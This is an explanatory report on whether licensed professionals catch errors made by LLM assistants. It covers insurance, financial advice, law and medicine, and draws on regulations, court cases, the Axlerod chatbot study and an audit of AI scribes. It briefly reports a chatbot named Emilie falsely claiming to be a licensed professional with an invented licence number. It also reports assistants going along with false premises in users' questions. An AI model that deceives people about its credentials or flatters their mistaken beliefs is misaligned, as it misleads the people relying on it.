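# Human oversight of LLM assistants in licensed professional services: do experts catch the errors?

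## What does it mean for a licensed professional to oversee an LLM assistant?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and drafts documents in ordinary language. An LLM assistant is a tool built on such a model that a professional uses while serving a client or patient. Doctors use these assistants to summarise research and write up visits. Lawyers use them to find cases and draft briefs, and insurance agents and financial advisers use them to search records and condense long documents. The assistants make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is for a licensed professional to check the output before a client or patient relies on it. This arrangement is commonly called human-in-the-loop review.

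How well the safeguard works depends on how often the expert catches errors, and most experiments on that come from medicine. Law has some evidence, much of it from court records, but insurance and financial advice have very little, so a finding about doctors may not apply to insurance agents.

AI tools are already common in medicine and law. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians reported using AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who only know of such a tool in their practice.) The State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's lawyers use AI, up from 30% two years before. Among those who use it, 63% use ChatGPT and only 30% use the most popular tool made for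 lawyers, so the assistant they oversee is often a general-purpose product that wasn't designed for their profession.

### What a licence adds

A licensed professional is someone who is authorised by a state or professional body to give a kind of advice or care, and who is accountable for it. In US insurance law, a licensed agent or broker is called an insurance producer.

In *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, which predates today's assistants, the legal scholar Claudia Haupt explains how the law protects clients by regulating professionals. Clients go to a professional because they lack knowledge they need, so they cannot easily tell good advice from bad. Licensing requirements are meant to ensure that professionals are competent before they take clients. Fiduciary duties then require them to act in the client's interest (loyalty) and to act competently and diligently (care). If the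 advice falls below the standard of the profession, the client can sue for malpractice, and the licensing body can discipline the professional.

Haupt argued that this framework mostly survives the arrival of AI, provided that AI complements a professional who supervises it. The supervisor already holds a licence and can be disciplined. Fear of suspension may change how a lawyer works, but it is unlikely to change how a machine-learning system does. Haupt added, however, that a licensed professional who does not understand the technology is not qualified to supervise it. A licence in medicine or insurance is evidence that the holder knows that field, but finding a machine's mistakes may be a separate skill.

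A recent Ohio case shows that a lawyer can be penalized for errors in a brief drafted with AI. *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (Court News Ohio, 2026) describes a Cleveland attorney who used AI to draft a brief that cited four nonexistent cases. Opposing counsel noticed, and she admitted the problem only when the judge questioned her. The federal court ordered her to pay $7,500. On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely, for this and other misconduct. The largest sum she owes, a $625,000 malpractice judgment, came from a separate dispute about a roof.

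### Why the tool often goes to the professional

Many firms have started with internal uses of generative AI rather than assistants that deal directly with clients. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, observed in its guidance *GenAI* that its members had begun with internal processes and information retrieval. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance and pensions supervisor, found a similar pattern in a survey of 347 European insurers, where 64% of the reported uses of generative AI were back-end tools and 36% faced customers. "Back-end" includes software that reads invoices and assistants that write code, so the 64% is not the share of tools that agents use while serving clients.

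Part of the reason is legal risk. In some fields the law reserves the work for a licensed person, and a chatbot cannot hold a licence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also lets therapists use AI for tasks such as keeping client records, provided they keep "full responsibility" for the outputs. The commentator Andres Lehtmets reads the EU's rules on selling insurance similarly. On his reading, the rules require distributors and their employees to have adequate knowledge, skills and good repute, and an AI tool cannot meet that requirement because it is not a person.

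In May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies over a chatbot named Emilie, which had told a state investigator that it was licensed in Pennsylvania and given a made-up licence number. Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen note in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* that the suit alleges no injury and does not contend that Emilie's answers were clinically wrong. The chatbot's claim to be a doctor was enough to bring the case. They expect such blatant cases to be rare, since most companies already disclaim any professional role.

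None of this is a general ban, and some firms do serve customers directly. Agency Checklists' *Liberty Mutual Launches Auto Insurance Quoting App in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that since May 28, 2026, drivers in seven US states have been able to get a personalised quote from the insurer Liberty Mutual inside ChatGPT. The quote comes from the company's own rating engine, and customers finalise their coverage and buy the policy on its website, without an agent having to check anything.

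The other reason for giving the tool to the professional is hallucination, which is content that an LLM states as fact although neither its sources nor reality supports it, such as the four cases in the Ohio brief. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a student facing a hard exam question. Training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so the model produces a plausible guess. Insurers in the EIOPA survey named hallucination more often than any other risk of generative AI. A customer who asks a chatbot whether her policy covers a burst pipe would struggle to spot a plausible wrong answer. An agent who has read hundreds of such policies should do better, but this is only a hope, and much of the case for human review depends on it.

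### Looking up, judging and drafting

How a reviewer could catch an error depends on what the professional asked the assistant to do.

Sometimes the professional uses the assistant to look up a fact, such as a policy number, the maximum dose of a drug or the holding of a case. The reviewer can check the answer by opening the source. Looking up facts is the most common use, or close to it. Legal research is the top use in Texas, at 53%. Among physicians, the top use is summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, although summarizing also involves some choice about what matters.

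An assistant's judgement is harder to check. A doctor who asks for the most likely diagnosis, or an adviser who asks whether a fund suits a client near retirement, can't simply look up the right answer. They can gather more evidence, but they must eventually compare the assistant's opinion with their own, and a professional who asked because they were unsure has only a weak opinion to compare it with. In the American Medical Association survey, 17% of physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis.

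Assistants also draft documents that the professional will sign or send. Thirty percent of physicians used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients' messages. The reviewer has to check these drafts for false statements and for omissions of relevant facts. Omissions are harder to notice because the reviewer has to remember what should have been there.

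One piece of work can involve both drafting and looking things up. The Cleveland brief was a draft, but it failed because four cases it cited did not exist, which anyone would have found by trying to look them up.

### Axlerod, an assistant for insurance agents

Looking up a fact should be the easiest of these uses to oversee, and insurance has a well-documented example. In *Introducing Axlerod*, Bradley, Hastings and Ahmed (2026) describe a chatbot they built with Safety Insurance, a regional insurer in Massachusetts, Maine and New Hampshire. The chatbot is meant for the independent agents who sell and service the company's policies.

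Axlerod uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and the LLM then answers from them, often with citations. The LLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, has no direct access to the insurer's data. It reaches the data through a small program that provides three tools: one fetches a policy's details by its number, another searches for a policy by the holder's name or address, and the last searches the company's manuals and procedures. The policy database holds about 730,000 personal and commercial policies.

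The agent types a question into a chat window inside the web application where agents already work. The program forwards the question to Gemini, along with instructions and a description of the tools. Gemini either replies at once or issues a tool call, which is a structured request for the program to run one of the searches. The program runs the search and returns the data, and Gemini writes the reply. If a search finds more than five policies, Axlerod is designed to prompt the agent for details that narrow the results. In the paper's sample conversation, an agent requests a customer's auto policy number, and Axlerod finds several candidates and prompts for a city or address. The agent enters the city, Fall River, and Axlerod returns one policy number with the insured names, the address and a link to the record.

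To measure accuracy, Bradley and colleagues picked active policies at random, asked Axlerod four kinds of question, each phrased several ways, and compared the replies with known answers. Axlerod got 1,118 of 1,200 right, or about 93%. The researchers also timed two people doing the same four tasks with and without Axlerod. The table gives both sets of results. Its counts of wrong answers are based on an assumed 300 queries per task, which matches the published percentages exactly.

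| Task | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Seconds without Axlerod | Seconds with Axlerod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a policy number | 80.7% | 58 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| List covered vehicles | 93.7% | 19 | 14.0 | 5.1 |
| Check automatic payment | 99.0% | 3 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Find the bill plan | 99.3% | 2 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The overall figure combines very different results. Once Axlerod has the right policy, it reads the billing details almost perfectly. But it fails to find the right policy from a name about one time in five, and Bradley and colleagues attribute most of those failures to common names.

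They built the tool for agents because, they argue, insurance producers have the domain expertise to interpret policy language, check the accuracy of outputs and detect hallucinated answers better than consumers can. They conclude that an agent-facing chatbot is the safer design.

The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The accuracy figures came from automated scripts and the researchers' own queries, with each reply scored against the known answer, so no agent had to decide whether to believe a reply. The timing test involved only two people, and the paper reports their speed but not whether they noticed any mistakes. The speed result is also a little uncertain, because the stated average without Axlerod is 7.55 seconds, while the four task times average about 8.1. Bradley and colleagues leave expanded testing with practising agents to future work.

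The premise may not fit these errors. Suppose Axlerod returns the policy number of the wrong Maria Silva. The number is genuine and has the right format, so years of experience with coverage disputes will not help the agent see that it belongs to someone else. The agent could catch the error by comparing the address beside the number with the customer's. The customer may be better than the agent at checking a list of covered vehicles, since she knows which cars she owns. An agent would notice at once if Axlerod failed to settle on a policy, but a confident answer about the wrong customer gives no such warning. The paper does not report how many of the 58 failures were of each kind.

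Checking also takes time, which the tool was meant to save. Axlerod saved its users an average of 2.42 seconds per task. Looking up a policy number with it was 2.3 seconds faster than with the old search, but an agent who confirmed each number by repeating that search would spend another 7.6 seconds. Following the link in the reply might be quicker, but nobody timed that.

To test the premise directly, researchers would give practising agents a series of answers containing seeded errors, mistakes inserted on purpose to see whether reviewers find them. They would then measure the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects or rejects. A low rate could reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. It could also reflect shared errors, cases that the expert and the model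 both get wrong. An agent who misreads an exclusion in the same way as the assistant will approve the mistake however carefully she reviews it.

Without a test of that kind, Axlerod's results describe only the assistant. 82 of the assistant's 1,200 answers were wrong, and the paper does not show how many of those an agent would have noticed before passing them on to a customer.

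## What do laws and professional rules require of the reviewer?

Most rules on AI assistants in the professions make a licensed person, or that person's firm, responsible for checking what the assistant produces. The main rules in insurance, financial advice, law and medicine, along with the European Union's AI Act, require a written policy, a signature, a record of the check or a product that makes checking possible. A few also call for tests of a firm's supervision or of the tool itself, but they set no detection rate for reviewers. None of these rules requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

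Some of the rules also cover less than their titles suggest. The main US insurance document is guidance for insurers, so it does not directly cover independent agents. The EU's rule on human oversight, which mentions automation bias, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Insurance

US states regulate insurance, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In late 2023, NAIC members adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin interprets existing law, and each state decides whether to adopt it. It is neither a model law nor a regulation, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* explains. By April 2025, 24 states had adopted it, according to Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*, which reported little sign of enforcement.

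Wisconsin's version is typical. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance expects every insurer in the state to keep a written program for governing AI that makes or supports regulated decisions. The program should cover staff training, audits and checks on vendors. Insurers decide how strong their controls need to be, and should consider, among other factors, how much humans take part in the final decision. Presumably more human involvement justifies lighter controls. That makes sense if the humans catch the mistakes, but the office does not ask insurers in the bulletin to show that they do.

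The bulletin includes expert review as a way to validate the model. An insurer may compare the model's performance with the judgement of experts. This comparison treats the experts' judgement as correct, so if the experts and the model make the same error, the error counts as a correct answer.

An independent insurance agent has different duties, which come mainly from licensing law. Under the NAIC's model licensing act, a state can suspend or revoke an agent's licence for incompetence or untrustworthiness. The act predates LLM assistants and contains no guidance on how an agent should check their output.

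Regulators have begun asking insurers for more evidence. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) describes the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a common set of questions that 12 states have been piloting in examinations and inquiries. The supplement isn't a law or a rating system, and in August 2026 the NAIC planned two more rounds of public comment before considering it for adoption at the fall national meeting. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, December 4, 2026) reports that the state's proposal would require ongoing testing of the AI itself and would require insurers to have ways to halt unauthorized AI actions. California is still collecting information, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

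The clearest instructions for insurance agents come from liability lawyers. Agencies buy errors and omissions (E&O) insurance against claims that their mistakes cost a client money. Ventura and Gittleman, in *5 Ways Insurance Agencies Can Reduce AI-Driven E&O Exposures*, advise that a qualified person check the terms, limits, deductibles, exclusions and endorsements in every quote or coverage summary against the policy forms before it reaches a client. They would also prohibit AI from binding coverage or giving coverage advice without human review. They tell agencies to keep records of the client's request, the AI's output, what staff verified or changed, and the coverage the client bought.

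Those records would help an agency defend itself, since they show that someone checked the work. The agency could also use them to count the errors its staff corrected. It still could not calculate a detection rate, because the records would not include the errors that staff missed.

### The "quoting assistant"

The law firm Husch Blackwell's *Deploying AI as a Tool for Your Insurance Business* describes a hypothetical case. An independent agency licenses a chatbot, sold as a "quoting assistant", from an outside company. The agency's licensed producers start relying on the chatbot's coverage recommendations without reviewing them. The agency has no written AI policy and does not tell customers they are dealing with AI. The chatbot routinely recommends too little coverage. It also uses zip codes to steer some customers to more expensive products without enough actuarial justification. Customers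 complain, and the state insurance department opens an inquiry.

Husch Blackwell says the licensed producer is liable, because licensed people cannot outsource their duties to an AI tool. The firm adds that the facts might breach unfair trade practices statutes and state anti-discrimination laws.

Even if the producers had checked every quote against the policy forms, that check would not have shown whether the cover was enough for the client. Suppose the assistant recommends $100,000 of liability cover to a homeowner. The insurer sells that limit and the exclusions match the form, so the quote passes. But whether $100,000 is enough depends on what the homeowner owns and could lose in a lawsuit, which isn't on the form. A good producer would ask her, but judging what a client needs takes longer than comparing two documents.

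The zip-code steering would be harder to catch. Each producer sees one recommendation at a time, and it might look reasonable, so even careful review of individual quotes would probably never reveal the pattern. Someone would have to compare many customers who have similar risks but live in different places. Husch Blackwell also recommends routine audits for bias, which could reveal the steering.

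The insurance bulletin also covers this case only partly. Wisconsin expects insurers to vet the AI systems they get from vendors, but here the agency bought the tool itself. The agency, which has six employees, would have to do the vetting, and its legal reasons to do so would come from the general licensing and trade-practice laws.

### Financial advice

FINRA has no separate rule for LLM assistants. It told firms in 2024 that its existing rules are technology-neutral, so they apply to AI-drafted text as they would to an employee's. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. Rule 2210 requires a registered principal (a qualified supervisor) to approve most material sent to more than 25 retail investors in any 30-day period. For correspondence with fewer people, firms can decide what to review based on risk. An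 AI-written fund summary sent to 30 clients would usually need a principal's approval, but the same summary emailed to one client might be read only by the adviser before it goes out.

Another FINRA rule, Rule 3120, comes closer to requiring proof. Firms must test and verify that their supervisory procedures are reasonably designed, and report the results to senior management each year. A firm could do this by planting errors in AI drafts and counting how many its supervisors found, but it could also comply by examining its procedures and a sample of past approvals.

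The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state regulates investment advisers. Advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and those registered with the SEC must review their compliance policies, and how well they have carried them out, at least once a year. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on advisers' and brokers' use of predictive technology, but withdrew it in June 2025. The proposal addressed conflicts of interest, so it would have done little about honest mistakes.

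Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also relies on existing rules, and said in 2025 that it did not plan new ones for AI. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor the outcomes those customers get. A separate regime makes named senior managers accountable for their parts of the business. Monitoring outcomes could eventually expose bad advice that a reviewer missed, but the harm from a bad pension recommendation may take twenty years to appear.

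### Law

The American Bar Association's main ethics guidance on generative AI is Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024. The opinion is advisory, because the states set the binding rules for lawyers. It says that a lawyer who relies on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent verification may breach the existing duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task.

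In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer wants an AI tool to summarise many long contracts. He need not read them all if he has already tried the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the contracts and found them accurate. This is a sensible way to decide how far to trust a tool, but it measures the tool's error rate without measuring the lawyer's. If he misread a clause in the sample, he might pass a summary with the same mistake.

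The duty is stricter when a document goes to court. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments are warranted, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. Florida's rule is more specific. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the state's Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 so that filings must include verification that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited".

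A lawyer can check that a case exists by looking it up. Confirming that a quotation is genuine takes longer, and confirming that the case supports the point takes longer still, because someone has to read and understand the case. UNC Law Library notes that courts have had to deal with nonexistent cases, false quotations, and real cases that don't support the point they are cited for.

Opposing counsel and the judge have reasons to look up the citations in a court filing, so a false verification may come to light and the lawyer may face sanctions. Most professional work lacks this check. For example, usually nobody else reviews a letter of advice to a client, and the verification rule does not cover it because the rule applies only to court filings.

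### Medicine

US medical-device law includes a test about expert review, but the test applies to the software and places no duty on the clinician. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision software from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules do not apply to it. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images and must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient. The FDA revised its guidance on the test in January 2026.

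If an assistant recommends a lower dose of a blood thinner and shows the guideline and kidney results that support it, the doctor can open both and decide whether she agrees. If it gave only the dose, she would have nothing to review, and the case for excluding the software would be much weaker. LLMs complicate this a little, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. The doctor can still judge whether the reasons are good, but she can't be sure they fully explain the answer.

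The test depends on what the software is meant to make possible. Developers don't have to show that doctors review the basis for a recommendation, or that doctors who review it reject bad recommendations.

Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, but the law does not define an adequate review. One doctor might compare the draft with the patient's chart, and another might skim it in five seconds. Both could leave out the notice, which might have led the patient to question the advice. The exemption makes sense only if doctors catch most of the errors in these drafts.

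### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has the most detailed rule on oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems and divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

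Article 14 does not require reviewers to catch a particular share of errors. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, it requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. It has no equivalent rule for diagnoses or insurance premiums.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls only on providers. The bias happens in the deployer's workplace, where the deployer controls factors such as workload and training. Deployers do have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

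Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that regulators could enforce the clause. To prove that a reviewer relied too heavily on the machine, a regulator would need to know what the reviewer should have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. They also suggest that the technical standards now in preparation should refer to current research on automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. Testing reviewers with seeded errors would partly solve this problem, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer. But such tests show only how reviewers handle planted errors, which may be easier to find than real ones.

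Article 14 was due to apply to many systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The regulation also softened a staff training duty that already applies. Firms previously had to make their best efforts to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, they now have to support the development of that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level.

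Many of the assistants that professionals use fall outside Article 14 because the Act does not class them as high-risk. The table applies the Act's lists to some typical tools. The last three rows are inferences. Annex III does not list those uses, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the annex as exhaustive.

| What the tool is meant to do | High-risk? | Article 14 applies from |
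|---|---|---|
| Assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance | Yes, unless exempt | December 2, 2027 |
| Assess a person's creditworthiness | Yes, unless exempt | December 2, 2027 |
| Help a judge research and apply the law | Yes, unless exempt | December 2, 2027 |
| Act as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
| Find car or home insurance policies for an agent | No | Does not apply |
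| Draft a brief for a lawyer in private practice | No | Does not apply |
| Summarise investment funds for an adviser | No | Does not apply |

Some emergency triage tools could be high-risk as medical devices, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The exemptions in the table are for systems that do only narrow or preparatory work. A tool that searches files for a life insurance underwriter might qualify, but one that recommends the premium probably would not. Systems that profile people cannot qualify. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), providers that market a general-purpose chatbot as suitable for almost anything cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service.

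In its draft guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so cannot by itself make the system low-risk. Such involvement can only help show that the system's task is minor. Under the US exclusion for clinical software, by contrast, the clinician's ability to review a recommendation is one of the factors that can exempt the software from device regulation altogether.

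### Do oversight rules make things worse?

A commentator quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart, so the policies don't provide the protection they are meant to provide. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because officials and vendors can answer criticism by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. On this view, a weak oversight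 rule can be worse than none, because without it the agency would have to defend the algorithm itself.

Green wrote about governments, before LLM assistants were common, and his conclusion may not apply to licensed professionals, because a doctor, for example, has years of training in the subject the assistant advises on. Still, his argument fits some of the rules above fairly well. AB 3030 removes a warning because a provider has reviewed the message, and the Cures Act can remove federal device regulation because a clinician could review the recommendation. If the reviewers miss most of the errors, patients will have lost a protection and gained little.

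In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, responsibility can fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened. She calls this human operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where the public blamed the operators and pilots although the design of the systems had contributed.

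Elish's argument only partly fits the quoting assistant. The producers could have reviewed the recommendations and chose not to, so it seems fair to hold them responsible for at least some of the inadequate coverage. But a producer who saw only her own customers had almost no chance of noticing the steering by zip code, and according to Husch Blackwell she is still liable for it. The vendor knew far more about how the tool worked. Ventura and Gittleman advise agencies to look at the indemnification terms in their AI contracts, which could shift some of the cost back to the vendor, but a small agency may not have the bargaining power to get favorable terms.

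The reply to both is that personal liability gives a producer who could lose her licence a reason to read the policy form, and gives a harmed client someone to sue and report. Claudia Haupt's defence of professional regulation rests partly on this threat of discipline. If the law excused professionals whenever an assistant was wrong, they would have less reason to check its work, and clients might have to pursue a software company whose contract disclaims responsibility for advice.

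This reply is stronger for some errors than for others. Liability can make people try harder, and finding an invented case or a wrong deductible mostly takes effort. It does much less for a doctor who finds the assistant's wrong diagnosis convincing, because she doesn't know there is an error to look for. Holding her liable afterwards might still compensate the patient.

Professionals could remain liable under Green's proposal. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to produce evidence that people can carry out the oversight it plans to rely on. The public could then review the agency's case. An insurance agency could do the equivalent by trying out the quoting assistant on its own producers, with some bad recommendations mixed in, before letting a customer depend on their review.

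## What errors do these assistants make, and which are hard to see?

It helps to sort errors by what a reviewer has to do to notice them. An insurance agency might test its agents by planting errors in the quoting assistant's work. A made-up policy form would be easy to catch, because the insurer has no such form. A quote that leaves out flood cover for a house beside a river would be much harder to catch, because everything the quote does include is correct.

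### What it takes to notice each error

A reviewer can catch an invented source by looking it up. In *Clinco*, a 2026 case in the US Tax Court, an attorney argued that a tax notice was invalid because it lacked a handwritten signature, and cited four cases in support. The judge concluded that an LLM had probably made up three of them. *A recipe for sanctions*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that one of the citations, "Cacchillo, 130 T.C. 132", leads to the middle of a different case, about tax relief for innocent spouses. The tax authority pointed out the errors in its reply, but the attorney cited one of the invented cases again in a later filing.

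When an assistant misdescribes a real source, the error takes longer to catch because someone has to read the source. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) collects errors of this kind from court filings. In one, a defence attorney in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a plaintiff must show in a defamation case. The case exists but doesn't address that point, so a reviewer who only confirmed that it was real would have missed the error. Reviewers still need to read the sources when the tool is made for lawyers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

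Sometimes the assistant fetches the wrong client or policy, like the wrong Maria Silva in the Axlerod example. The reviewer has to compare a second detail, such as an address or date of birth, to catch the error.

A lawyer can look up a cited rule, read it, and still miss that it is outdated or from the wrong jurisdiction. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited authority must exist and also apply in the right place, at the right date and in the right kind of proceeding. Suppose a life insurer asks its lawyer when the EU's human oversight rule will apply to its pricing model. An assistant that relied on the AI Act as first published would answer August 2026 and could cite the correct article, but the date has since been postponed to December 2027. To catch the error, the lawyer would need to know about the postponement already or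 check for amendments every time.

Tests of legal tools provide little evidence of how often assistants make errors about jurisdiction or date. Only three of the 317 questions in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) depended on either. *VLAIR*, Vals AI's 2025 test of legal research products, had 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Scores averaged 14 points lower on those questions, and the human lawyers who took the same test also did worse on them. Such questions may well be as hard for the reviewer as for the assistant.

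To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what should have been there. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise doctors' notes on 100 emergency visits. One summary left out that staff had activated a "code stroke", the alert for a suspected stroke. Another left out the measured pressure inside the patient's eye. A doctor reading either summary on its own would see nothing wrong with it. To catch the omission, she would have to remember the patient or go back to the original note, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

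Finally, an assistant may agree with a mistake in the question. Das and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did. This may be the hardest error for the professional to notice, because the answer confirms what she already believed. A colleague who had not asked the question would be more likely to notice it.

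A legal expert wrote a separate set of questions for the same study, including 26 with false premises about the GDPR. A system using GPT-5 made at least one unsupported claim in 31% of its answers to the false-premise questions, compared with 16% for general research questions. Some of those claims may have been unrelated to the false premise. Assistants sometimes catch mistakes in a question. Vals AI accidentally named the wrong jurisdiction in one of its questions, and three of the four AI products it tested noticed the error, as did the lawyers.

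### An audit of three AI scribes

The most detailed recent count of errors comes from medicine, where AI scribes write clinical notes from a recording or transcript of a consultation and a clinician then signs them. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 audit of three commercial scribes. The researchers did the study at Composo, where they build commercial AI evaluation tools. They tested none of their own products and released their prompts and findings, but their company stands to gain if buyers decide that scribes need more evaluation.

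The audit worked as follows:

1. The researchers assembled 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors playing the patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and 40 were scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves. None involved a real patient.
2. They ran the consultations through the three scribes. One scribe wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes. No scribe had access to a patient record.
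3. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times. Eleven passes each hunted for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the last looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 errors and then dropped those it rated unimportant, which left 5,898.
4. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript, under an instruction to reject it if rejection was at all defensible. Where the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. The panel upheld 618 candidates.
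5. Two doctors checked small samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. The lead author, who is a physician, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors, and a doctor from outside the study agreed with all 12 that she saw.

Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one upheld error. The 618 findings include repeats, because several passes could find the same mistake. The researchers estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

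In ten telephone consultations, two of the scribes recorded a physical examination. In one of those calls, the clinician said that she would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still had an examination section, with a description of the rash. The clinician could easily catch this error if she read that part of the note, but a doctor who opened the record a year later would have no reason to doubt the description.

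Other errors would be harder to notice, even for the clinician who was there. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording did not pick up the patient's answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe wrote down an allergy to aspirin. That could lead someone to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note listed an ECG, a test of the heart's rhythm, as done in clinic that day, although the patient still had to arrange it with reception. Both entries look ordinary in a clinical note, so the clinician would have to remember the conversation to notice that they were wrong.

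The study's design probably inflated the number of errors. Some were made-up names, sexes and dates, which a hospital's own system would often have filled in. Without those, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The study also didn't compare the AI notes with notes written by doctors. Fox and colleagues cite another company's evaluation of its own scribe, in which reviewers flagged hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits.

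The 31.3% is the share of the 565 draft notes that contained errors before any clinician had reviewed them. The researchers did not measure how many of these errors a signing clinician would find, so the figure is not a rate of missed errors.

### Why the count depends on the standard

The panel's instruction to reject any candidate error it could defensibly reject had a very large effect on the result. To measure that effect, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rejudge 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes, with a new instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same. They also checked how each model on the original panel had voted individually.

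| Who judged, and under which instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of faulty notes ranges from 28% to 97%, depending on who judges and by what standard. The looser review upheld every error that the panel had upheld and 889 more, so the two standards differ only in strictness. For example, the panel upheld 4% of the candidate errors involving text under the wrong heading, while the looser review upheld 89%, since misplaced text is rarely false but usually worth fixing.

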